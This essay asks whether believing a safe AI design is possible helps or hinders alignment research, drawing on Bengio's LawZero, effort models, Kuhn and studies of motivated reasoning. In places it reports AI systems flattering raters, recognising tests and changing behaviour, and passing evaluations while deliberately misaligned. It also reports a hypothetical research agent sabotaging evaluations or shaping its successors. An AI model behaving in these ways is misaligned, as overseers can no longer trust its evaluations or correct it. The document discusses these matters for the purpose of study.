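# Does believing a safe AI design is possible help or hinder research progress?

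## What it means to believe a safe AI design is possible

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. It is a central problem of AI safety, the field that studies the harm very capable systems could do. People in the field disagree about how hard alignment is. Some are confident that a solution exists, some think the problem is nearly hopeless, and others say one should work on it whatever the odds. These attitudes may affect how hard people try, what they fund, how much evidence satisfies them, and whether a company goes ahead and builds a system. Whether believing that a safe design is possible helps or hinders research depends first on what "possible" means, since the word covers several quite different claims.

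### Alignment and safe design

A safe AI design is a way of building a highly capable AI system that gives good reason to expect the system will not cause serious harm of its own accord. Without good reason to expect this, a design is not safe, even if the system built from it turns out to be harmless by luck. This definition does not cover harm that people cause by misusing the system.

The narrower term "safe by design" describes a system that is safe because of how its makers built it, rather than because of checks and corrections they added afterwards, such as a filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes attempts to build in safety by separating the ability to predict from the tendency to act. Researchers hope to build non-agentic systems, which make predictions without pursuing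 goals in the world and could help oversee systems that do act.

Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives a common one that covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. It adds that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so current research in practice aims only at behaviour. That is an easier target, but a system can behave as intended every time someone has checked and still behave differently the next time.

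The gap between intention and result comes from the way developers train these systems. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that developers first train a model to imitate an enormous body of human writing. Then they use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely through trial and error. Part of the reward depends on whether human raters approve of the model's answers, or whether another AI system predicts that they would. Nobody writes the goal down, and a model can often win approval more easily by flattering people than by telling them the truth.

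Two experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* show how this goes wrong. In one, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Collect the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not have known from the agent's success in training which of the two it had learned.

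### Why nobody can yet show that a more capable system is safe

Engineers can put numerical bounds on the likelihood that a jet engine or nuclear reactor will fail. Casper and Mindermann report that comparable techniques cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems, the most capable ones at a given time. Developers rely heavily on tests instead, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Passing such an evaluation is therefore poor evidence that a model is aligned.

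Developers could instead look inside the system. They can read every number in the network, but that is far from understanding what the numbers compute. Some companies now use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to supplement their tests. Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how much the newer techniques improve on simpler methods.

All this gets harder as systems become more capable, because the people checking their work may no longer be able to follow it. The main proposal for dealing with this is scalable oversight, in which humans and weaker systems supervise stronger ones, for instance by having two strong systems argue against each other. These methods might not extend to superhuman systems, and nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*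 (2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman yet.

Good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence about such systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios in current systems, and warned that the relevant dynamics may emerge at capability levels nobody has tested. For the same reason, failures in present systems do not show that every later design must fail. Pistillo and colleagues quote company leaders who concede that the problem remains open, including one who says that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". That statement describes what laboratories have done so far and does not rule out a later solution.

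### Four claims inside "possible"

Someone who says that a safe AI design is possible may be making any of these claims:

1. A safe design exists in principle.
2. People can find it.
3. They can find it in time.
4. Developers will adopt it.

Whether a safe AI design exists in principle does not depend on what anyone believes. An impossibility result, a proof that no method can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions, would count against the claim that one exists, but only as far as the assumptions hold. The claim is also quite weak, because a design could exist that nobody ever thinks of.

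Finding a safe AI design takes ingenuity and the ability to recognise the right answer. Current tests are so poor that a group could have a safe design without being able to show that it is safe, or wrongly believe it had found one.

"In time" means before someone builds a system whose failure would be irreversible. Whether that happens largely depends on how many attempts researchers get, and people who agree that a safe design exists can still disagree about that. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that humanity's first scientific theories often fail when tested against reality, and that people who fail this test do not get to retrain the system and try again. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, takes the opposite view in Transformer's article.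 He expects many survivable failures, since new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly, which leaves no single model with a decisive advantage.

The deadline may also come before the first superhuman system. AI companies increasingly delegate their own research to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a misaligned agent in that position could influence the training of its successors or sabotage the evaluations meant to catch them. The search for a safe design would then depend on systems that may not be safe themselves.

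Whether a safe design is adopted depends on companies and governments. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told an interviewer in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that we will not get it without regulation. His reason, as Transformer reports it, is that companies would need to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the levels people accept from other sources, such as nuclear reactors. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods. In those cases the method was available in time, but the developer applied it poorly or not at all. These were methods for today's systems, so the cases are better evidence about incentives than about whether developers would also fail to properly apply a complete safe design.

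Invented numbers make the difference between the claims visible. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.9 that a safe design exists and that people can find it. Given that, she puts the chance of finding it in time at 0.4. Given that too, she puts the chance of adoption at 0.5. Her probability for the whole chain is the product:

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18

A researcher can truthfully tell a journalist that safe AI is almost certainly possible, but that probably no one will build it in time and use it. Her optimism is about whether a safe design can exist, so it is compatible with pessimism about the overall outcome.

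The arithmetic also shows where her doubts lie. If she were certain that people can find a safe design, her total would rise only from 0.18 to 0.20. If a law raised the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.8, her total would rise to about 0.29. A colleague might reach the same 0.18 from 0.3, 0.8 and 0.75. Because the colleague doubts that there is a safe design to find, the two would still disagree about much of what a funder would want to know.

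Her remaining 0.82 includes cases where no catastrophe occurs, because developers stop short of building dangerous systems or build systems that prove harmless although nobody had good reason to expect it. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

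People do hold such combinations of views. Bengio says he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control, yet CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. Leike remarks that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet.

Belief can change the later probabilities in the chain, though not whether a design exists. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, as calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, an estimate of the chance of finding the design in time is partly a forecast of effort, and the forecaster's own confidence may affect that effort. A confident researcher may work harder, or may conclude, like Garriga-Alonso, that he is no longer needed.

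### Estimate, disposition and commitment

"Optimism", like "possible", has several meanings. It can be an estimate that success is likely, a disposition to expect good outcomes whatever the evidence in a particular case, or a commitment to work on a problem as if it could be solved. A person can make that commitment without thinking success is likely, and someone with a cheerful disposition can still estimate that it is unlikely.

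An exchange from December 2023 shows what happens when these are confused. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had launched a website called "AI Optimists" and an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes was much more pessimistic, but he treated their view as an estimate and responded to their arguments.

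Another critic, a self-described lifelong optimist, objected to optimism itself, which he defined as a tendency to give good outcomes more weight than their expected value and bad outcomes less. He welcomed that tendency in someone trying out a new research approach, where failure wastes only time and effort. But he thought it was dangerous in judgements about whether humanity can control superintelligent AI, largely regardless of how hard control turns out to be. Belrose replied that she and Pope instead used the word to mean a belief that alignment is easy, together with some ethical and political values. The critic answered that a neutral view would have come with more caveats, and a third participant objected that a balanced look at the evidence may lead to a strong conclusion.

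The critic was attacking a disposition, while Belrose was defending an estimate. Whether 1% was the right figure or 30% would have been better depends on the evidence, not on the temperament of the people who gave the figure. But the critic was right that a disposition can bias an estimate. He said that when he wants to found a company, he convinces himself it will work and unconsciously gives more weight to the favourable evidence.

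Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for searching for and weighing evidence unevenly because one wants a conclusion to be true. In *"If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies"*, Bengio (2026) describes how he once played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. Pessimists can reason this way too, since someone who has staked their reputation on predicting disaster has a reason to defend that prediction.

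The standard check on an estimate is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. An overconfident forecaster is more confident than the evidence or their track record warrants. Nobody can score a forecast about the arrival of a safe AI design this way, because it concerns a single event that has not happened. People can score the forecaster's record on smaller, nearer-term questions, which is useful but indirect evidence.

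People can be committed to making AI safe even if they put a low probability on success. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can, even though they see a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. Bengio quotes this as a kind of fatalism, but it is also an example of commitment with a low estimate. Whether it is admirable depends partly on whether the work improves the outcome or only speeds up the race.

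### What counts as progress

Research progress means finding things that are true and useful for safety. Papers, money and morale may lead to such findings, but they don't count as progress by themselves. For example, Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Persuading two governments to fund this work is an achievement, but it will count as research progress only when the money leads to a discovery.

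Casper and Mindermann warn against "safetywashing", the use of safety as a motive for work that has no net value for safety. Their example is methods for overseeing very capable systems, which developers could also use to push capabilities beyond what humans can reliably monitor. Such a result might make everyone less safe even if it is true and ingenious.

Discouraging findings can be progress. The discovery that standard evaluations cannot distinguish a deliberately misaligned model from an ordinary one was probably discouraging, but researchers learned from it not to rely on those evaluations. A belief that raises morale but makes researchers less receptive to such discoveries would hinder research.

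People take four positions on whether believing a safe AI design is possible helps or hinders research. Some hold that it helps, because people rarely search long and hard for something they do not expect to find. Others hold that it hinders, because confident people accept weak evidence, stay too long with failing approaches and build too soon. A third group holds that effort should not depend on belief, because the stakes justify working on the problem whatever the odds. A fourth cares less about any one researcher's belief than about the mix of beliefs in the field, because a community with both believers and doubters can pursue bold ideas and still catch its mistakes.

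## The case that belief helps

Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for research on neural networks that underlies today's AI. He has changed his mind about safe AI more publicly than most people. Around 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, he felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, he told Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. By January 2026 he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, and by October he was even more confident. His own project is therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether belief in a safe design helps research.

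### Bengio's confidence and LawZero's funding

Bengio credits his change of mind to a line of thinking he pursued at LawZero, which he founded in June 2025, rather than to a single breakthrough. LawZero calls the resulting plan Scientist AI. A Scientist AI would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of imitating human writing and pleasing its users. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that most of the training text would be tagged as something somebody said. A much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs, would be presented as fact. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to find the best explanation for their writing it, and the rest of its training data would make a flat Earth a poor explanation.

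LawZero wants to use this non-agentic predictor first as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that another AI system's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. Bengio hopes to build agents from the same predictor later. He has theorems about how it would behave under stated conditions, but LawZero has not yet trained one at full scale. He also concedes that few researchers who worry about catastrophic risks share his confidence.

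Meanwhile LawZero's funding grew. In spring 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, the commitment of more than $200 million that Bengio cited in October.

Bengio's confidence probably helped bring in the money. LawZero described the investment as a sign of strong confidence in its technical approach, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised the project as novel and mathematically grounded. A founder who said he had no idea how to make AI safe could hardly have asked for such a sum. But the ministers and LawZero also gave reasons that would have applied equally if Bengio had been only mildly hopeful. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of sovereign AI capacity, and its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke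 of jobs and competitive industries. LawZero pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had crossed safety boundaries.

The order of events fits poorly with the view that belief comes first. Bengio turned to safety research when he was desperate, and the research made him confident. Philanthropists also did not respond much to his growing optimism. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from November 2026, puts LawZero's launch funding at $40 million. Whether that figure is in Canadian or US dollars, LawZero had most of its philanthropic money on the day it opened. By October, the money may even have been adding to his confidence. Bengio mentioned the government commitments, and a plan to secure billions more, just before he wrote that he had never been so confident.

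Temperament probably doesn't explain the change, since Bengio told CBS News that he is "an optimist by nature" and presumably he was one in 2023 as well. The story lacks a comparison with scientists who were just as sure of their own designs and attracted no support. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, so his case is weak evidence of what confidence would do for an unknown researcher. It also doesn't show whether Scientist AI works.

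### Confidence and effort

A more general argument is that people work harder when they think the work will pay off. A small model makes this precise. Suppose a researcher decides how much effort, e, to put into a problem. She believes that each unit of effort adds b to her chance of success. Success is worth 1 to her, and effort costs her e²/2, so each additional hour costs more than the last. Her expected gain is

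b × e − e²/2

One more unit of effort gains her b and loses her e, so she works until the two are equal, at e = b. If she believes effort is twice as productive, she works twice as hard.

Her results depend on the true chance of success per unit of effort. The table compares accurate beliefs with a belief of 0.6 for three values of that chance. The last column shows the value to society minus the cost of her effort, assuming success is worth three times as much to society as to her.

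| True chance | Believed chance (and effort) | Probability of success | Researcher's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

When the true chance is 0.3, the overconfident researcher works twice as hard as the accurate one and succeeds twice as often. On average she gains nothing, because the burden of her effort offsets her entire reward, but society benefits from her mistake. This plausibly describes much research, since a safe AI design would be worth far more to the world than to the person who found it. People who correctly estimate their own rewards would then do too little research.

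With these numbers, her overestimate leaves society better off only if it is less than five times the true chance. If the true chance is 0.1, for example, believing it is 0.6 is worse for society than being right. If the problem has no solution, all effort is wasted, and the most confident researchers waste the most.

In the model, better incentives can also raise effort without anyone holding a false belief. The accurate researcher does too little because she gets only a third of what success is worth. If a funder promised her a prize that made success worth 3 to her, she would choose an effort of 0.9 while still believing the true value of 0.3. Society's gain would be 0.405, more than overconfidence produced. So the argument for inflated belief is strongest where good incentives are hard to arrange. Alignment may be such a case, because a funder would have to recognise a safe design to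 reward it.

In this model, confidence changes only how hard she works. Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, consider people who also perform better when they feel confident, as a nervous speaker does once he calms down. In their model, a person faces a series of risky tasks and judges his chances by the successes and failures he remembers. If he forgets some of the failures, he performs better, but he also takes on some tasks he should have declined. As long as the bias is small, those extra tasks do him almost no harm, because they were nearly worth doing anyway. So he is better off with a little overconfidence, though perhaps not with a lot.

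In the table's terms, if believing that her chance is 0.6 raises the researcher's true chance from 0.3 to 0.4, her own gain is 0.06. It would have been 0.045 if she had been accurate, so she benefits from her mistake too. Experiments would have to test whether confidence has any such effect on research that takes years, since the effect of nerves on a speaker is weak evidence about it.

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, give another reason why a person might want to think well of her chances. People often put off what they know they ought to do, because the effort is immediate and the reward comes later. Suppose the researcher gives future success only half its weight when she sits down to work. If she accurately believes her chance of success is 0.3, she does 0.15 units of work, though in advance she would have wanted to do 0.3. If she believes it is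 0.6, her overconfidence offsets her weak will and she does the 0.3 she planned. Bénabou and Tirole add that this can defeat itself, because a person who knows that she tends to forget bad news has reason to distrust her own confidence.

All these arguments assume that more confidence means more effort, but sometimes it means less. Bénabou and Tirole discuss cases where talent can substitute for effort, so someone who is sure of her talent works less. The same can happen in a whole field. If the researcher believes there is a 50% chance that others will solve alignment without her, her effort matters only in the other half of cases. Her belief of 0.6 then produces an effort of 0.3, the same as a colleague who believes 0.3 and expects no help. Garriga-Alonso's decision to quit AI safety work is an example. Belief motivates people only if they think their own work will make the difference,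 so general optimism about AI may not motivate them.

Extra effort on one approach may also take effort away from another. Suppose the extra 0.3 units come out of an approach that has a true chance of 0.5 per unit. If the researcher had kept to her accurate belief, there would have been about a 23% chance that at least one of the two approaches succeeded. Moving everything to her less promising favourite lowers that to 18% for the same total effort.

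### Searching for a solution one expects to find

Persistence may matter more than effort. Researchers often fail for years before they succeed, and someone who doubts that there is anything to find will probably stop sooner. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn compared most scientific work to solving puzzles. Someone solving a crossword knows it has a solution, and a scientific community that shares a theory and a set of methods likewise picks problems that it can assume have solutions. Kuhn argued that scientists are driven by the conviction that, with enough skill, they will solve a puzzle nobody has solved before.

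Kuhn thought this conviction helped research because it kept scientists on narrow problems long enough to study them in depth. In one of his examples, Newton's theory predicted only half of the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, for about sixty years after Newton's first calculation. Occasionally someone proposed changing the law of gravity, but most astronomers kept assuming that the theory could account for the motion. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics used to apply it. If astronomers had given up on Newton's theory after ten years of failure, they would have abandoned one that was good enough for this problem.

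Believing that a solution exists gives a researcher more reason to keep searching after repeated failures. Suppose two researchers are each testing ten equally promising approaches, of which at most one works, and would recognise success if they saw it. The first is certain that one of the approaches works, so after eight failures she gives the next one a 50% chance. The second starts out 50% confident that any of them works. After eight failures, his confidence falls to about 17%, and he gives the next approach about an 8% chance. If a solution exists, the first researcher is more likely to keep looking long enough to find it.

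If there is no solution, she tries all ten and then suspects that she bungled one of them. The failures can't change her mind, because she ruled out the alternative before she started. Kuhn saw that scientists tend to blame failure on the researcher rather than the theory. After the success with the Moon, astronomers were just as patient with an oddity in Mercury's orbit and looked for an unseen planet that might be causing it, but there was none. Explaining the orbit required a new theory of gravity, which Einstein supplied in 1915.

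It is doubtful that alignment is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. He said that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, often are not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution. AI safety has also had unusually little agreement on theory and method. So Kuhn's argument doesn't justify assuming that a safe design exists. But it does suggest that making this assumption could give a group a reason to stop debating whether the problem is hopeless and a way to decide what to try next.

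LawZero seems to work in this way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the theory guides its practical choices. For instance, it rules out reinforcement learning for training the predictor, since the predictor must get no signal about the consequences of its own predictions, and this leaves the team fewer things to try. The team also met an early setback when most of the openly available models it tested lost performance on standard benchmarks after a little additional training of any kind. This makes it harder to show that Scientist AI training leaves a model's abilities intact. Bengio thinks this happened because the models had been fitted too closely to the benchmarks, and he said he was confident that his team could find a way around the problem.

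He is probably right about that, since the losses appeared whatever the additional training was. But a committed group would want to blame the test for a loss of ability even if its own method had caused it. Bengio's plan to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data should help show whether the method or the test is at fault. A group can persist much more safely if it has said in advance which result would count against its method.

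### Promises that attract money

Researchers cannot work for long without funding, and they usually have to ask for it before they have results. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reviews sociological work on expectations and describes them as "performative", meaning that a statement about the future can help bring that future about. A promising forecast attracts funders, partners and recruits, whose help makes it more likely to come true.

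Harro van Lente, one of the sociologists in that group, had described the other half of the process in *Promising Technology* (1993). Once others accept a promise, it turns into a requirement. Funders set targets and expect researchers to meet them, and competitors feel they have to keep up. Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. The prediction held for decades partly because chip makers planned around it, since each expected its rivals to keep pace and did not want to fall behind.

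Bengio's funding strategy depends on the same process. He told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be "peanuts" next to the budgets of the leading AI companies, but enough for a proof of concept. A successful proof of concept could then persuade companies to spend the billions that a full-scale model would cost. Each stage needs people who will pay for the next one before anyone knows that it works. He is recruiting on the same basis. In his October letter to employees of the leading AI companies, he wrote that there is a path and that LawZero lacks time and people like them.

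LawZero's promises have already begun to constrain its work. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Such a date can help research by giving outsiders something to check, but it can also push a group towards whatever it can show soonest. Bengio says that training a model from scratch by the new method keeps the mathematical guarantee, while adapting an existing model is much cheaper and gives a more capable system but loses the guarantee. He thinks the adapted model would probably be fine anyway, and a deadline gives LawZero a reason to agree with him.

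LawZero has moved towards shorter-term goals. Bengio told CBS News in November that it did so because dangerous systems were arriving sooner than he had expected, and he wanted results that could have an effect earlier. He did not mention funders. His explanation may well be complete, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible change of plan from a concession to funders.

Funding research based on what it promises works badly when funders cannot judge those promises. They may reward whoever sounds most confident, which gives researchers a reason to keep their doubts quiet. MacKenzie (1990) found a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy*, his study of nuclear missile guidance, where people who relied on the technology without building it tended to be more confident in it than its builders were. If a well-funded project then fails to deliver, the disappointment can also hurt neighbouring projects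 that promised less.

The other danger is that confident people draw money away from better ideas. This may not have happened with LawZero. Ministers justified its grant by talking about sovereignty, jobs and infrastructure, so much of the money would probably not have gone to another alignment group. Bengio also wants researchers to try several approaches, and he told 80,000 Hours that nobody, including him, has a guarantee that the companies' current methods will fail. The risk would be greater if he and his rivals were competing for a single philanthropic budget.

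### Resignation among people who expect the worst

Those who argue that belief helps also say that despair hinders research. Their best-known recent source is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic. Coxon told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, that he had discussed leaving with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. He said they stayed anyway, in an atmosphere of "almost resignation" about the race.

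This attitude could do harm even if everyone who holds it works hard. People who think the race will go on whatever they do have little reason to object, ask for different conditions or help build an alternative. If enough of them reason this way, the race will go on because they all expected it to. Coxon challenged this reasoning in his resignation posts. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the moment to call for change. Bengio quoted Coxon's account in his October letter shortly before he offered LawZero as another place to work. In November he urged the public not to fall into "desperation and powerlessness".

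Coxon's account is weak evidence because he was describing other people's motives. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The colleagues he described may have thought they could do more good by staying.

Their pessimism was also about the race, so more confidence that a safe design exists would not necessarily have led them to act. Pessimism about alignment itself does not always stop people from working on it, either. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has continued to work on the problem, though he replied to Coxon that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

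Coxon also blamed confidence. In his posts he said that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. By his account, this kind of faith in one's own group keeps the race going at least as effectively as resignation does. Encouragement also fails if the resigned people are right that nobody can stop the race. Careful work inside a company might then be the most useful thing left to do, and false hope would draw people away from it.

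### Writing about AI as training data

Apart from any effect on morale, pessimism might do harm through AI training data. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many descriptions of AI systems that lie, seek power or turn on their makers. A model might learn from these descriptions that AI assistants behave this way. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. If it is real, people who write about their fears of AI could make the outcomes they describe more likely.

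Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The four differed in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read ordinary web text, including whatever that text contained about AI.
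- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most text about AI with a blocklist, which flagged about 9% of the main training data.
- A third model read ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1% of its training data.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus the same share of invented documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high.

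The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. In one scenario the model designs its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which the researchers had based on articles and similar sources. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and made no documents for them, so that they could see whether the effects carried over to new situations. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

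| Training text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect, which carried over to the held-back questions. The bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and only on the questions they covered. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed science fiction, news and technical work together, so the result doesn't show which kind caused this.

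Tice and colleagues then put all four models through a simple version of the further training that developers give commercial models before release. When they instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the baseline 34%. Surprisingly, the model with the bad examples now did better than the baseline, possibly because later training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it. The effect of bad examples did persist in some versions of the experiment in which the researchers added them only near the end of the initial training. Adding good examples late still brought most of the benefit. The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

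Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world. Models this small cannot carry out the long, complicated tasks in which a capable system might do serious harm. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and they left out the kinds of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. No one knows whether the effect would survive that training in a much larger model.

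Even if it does, the experiment gives little support to the view that researchers should sound more hopeful. The helpful documents described AI systems behaving well, often after considering the harmful option and rejecting it, rather than researchers who expected to succeed. An optimistic essay on alignment might contain no such example, and a pessimistic one could describe in detail how a safe system ought to act. The results also give pessimists little reason to keep quiet, because the bad examples had a small effect that training often reversed. A developer who worries about gloomy text can add good examples to the training data, and the people who write them don't have to believe a safe design is possible.

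## The case that belief hinders

Bengio's experience also supports the opposite view. In his October letter, he described how he used to talk himself out of worrying about AI by telling himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would find fixes before it was too late. The second belief was optimism about safe AI, and it let him leave the search for a safe design to others while he went on making AI more capable.

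His account is imperfect evidence. He wrote it years afterwards, in a letter urging people to leave their jobs, and people often misremember their motives. He may also have made an ordinary mistake about timing, since he says ChatGPT made him realise that AI was much further advanced than he and many others had assumed. But that would not explain why he was so sure that somebody else would solve the problem. He attributes that certainty to motivated reasoning.

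### How people reach the conclusions they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished between wanting the right answer to a question, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), and wanting a particular answer (a directional goal). People with either goal may think hard, but they draw on different facts and rules.

On Kunda's account, a researcher who wants to believe that her design is safe can't simply decide to believe it, because she also wants to be rational. Instead, she searches her memory for facts and rules of inference that favour the conclusion, and tries to build a case that she thinks would convince a neutral observer. She accepts the conclusion if she succeeds and gives it up otherwise. She feels objective throughout, because she doesn't notice that she would have recalled different facts if she had wanted the opposite conclusion.

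Several experiments support this account. In one, psychologists led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked to recall their own behaviour, the first group produced more introverted memories, and sooner. In another, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little.

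Wishful thinking seems to explain the difference among women better than a prior belief among heavy coffee drinkers that caffeine was harmless. Men who drank a lot of coffee presumably held the same belief, but they found the article as convincing as other men did. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risk as mild. Many of the other studies Kunda reviewed lack such a comparison, so prior beliefs could explain their results.

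Knowing about research methods may not stop anyone from judging a study by whether they like its conclusion. In a later caffeine experiment, people who disliked a study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound. They still recognised that some parts were stronger than others, so they had read the study carefully. A trained scientist can think of more objections to a study than a layperson, and may therefore find it easier to dismiss a study with an unwelcome conclusion.

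Kunda stressed that wishes have limited influence on what people believe when the evidence is clear. An engineer who wants her bridge to stand, for example, must still accept that it has collapsed. The evidence in alignment is unusually unclear. A misaligned model can pass the evaluations, and experts disagree about what the results mean for more capable systems, so a researcher who wants her model to be aligned can build a respectable case for almost any conclusion.

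A partial remedy is to tell people, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgements to others. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people told this beforehand made fewer errors, while telling them afterwards made no difference. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, traced overconfidence partly to people's habit of looking for reasons that support the answer they have chosen. Asking people for a reason they might be wrong made their confidence more realistic, but asking for a reason they were right did not.

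### Error bars that are too narrow

Physics lets us measure scientists' overconfidence, because physicists publish an error bar with each measurement and later work often shows how far off they were. If they judge their uncertainty well, the true value should fall outside their 98% ranges only 2% of the time. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old values of the fundamental constants with better, later ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

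Their best-known example is the speed of light. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge put it at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, and wrote that the value had at last settled down. The accepted value is about 299,792, so his error was roughly four times the margin he gave. According to *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), measurements from the 1930s and 1940s were too low but agreed so closely that some physicists proposed that the speed of light had changed.

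A standard error bar should miss the true value about 32% of the time, but some misses were far too large for this to explain. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in a reprint of *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, mention six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

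Such agreement suggests that physicists were influencing one another. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes an unusual case that Henrion and Fischhoff found, in which the error bars looked too wide. The experimenters were measuring a ratio that they knew should equal exactly one if all the calibrations were correct. Their results clustered so tightly around one that, given the stated errors, the odds of this happening by chance were 1 in 200.

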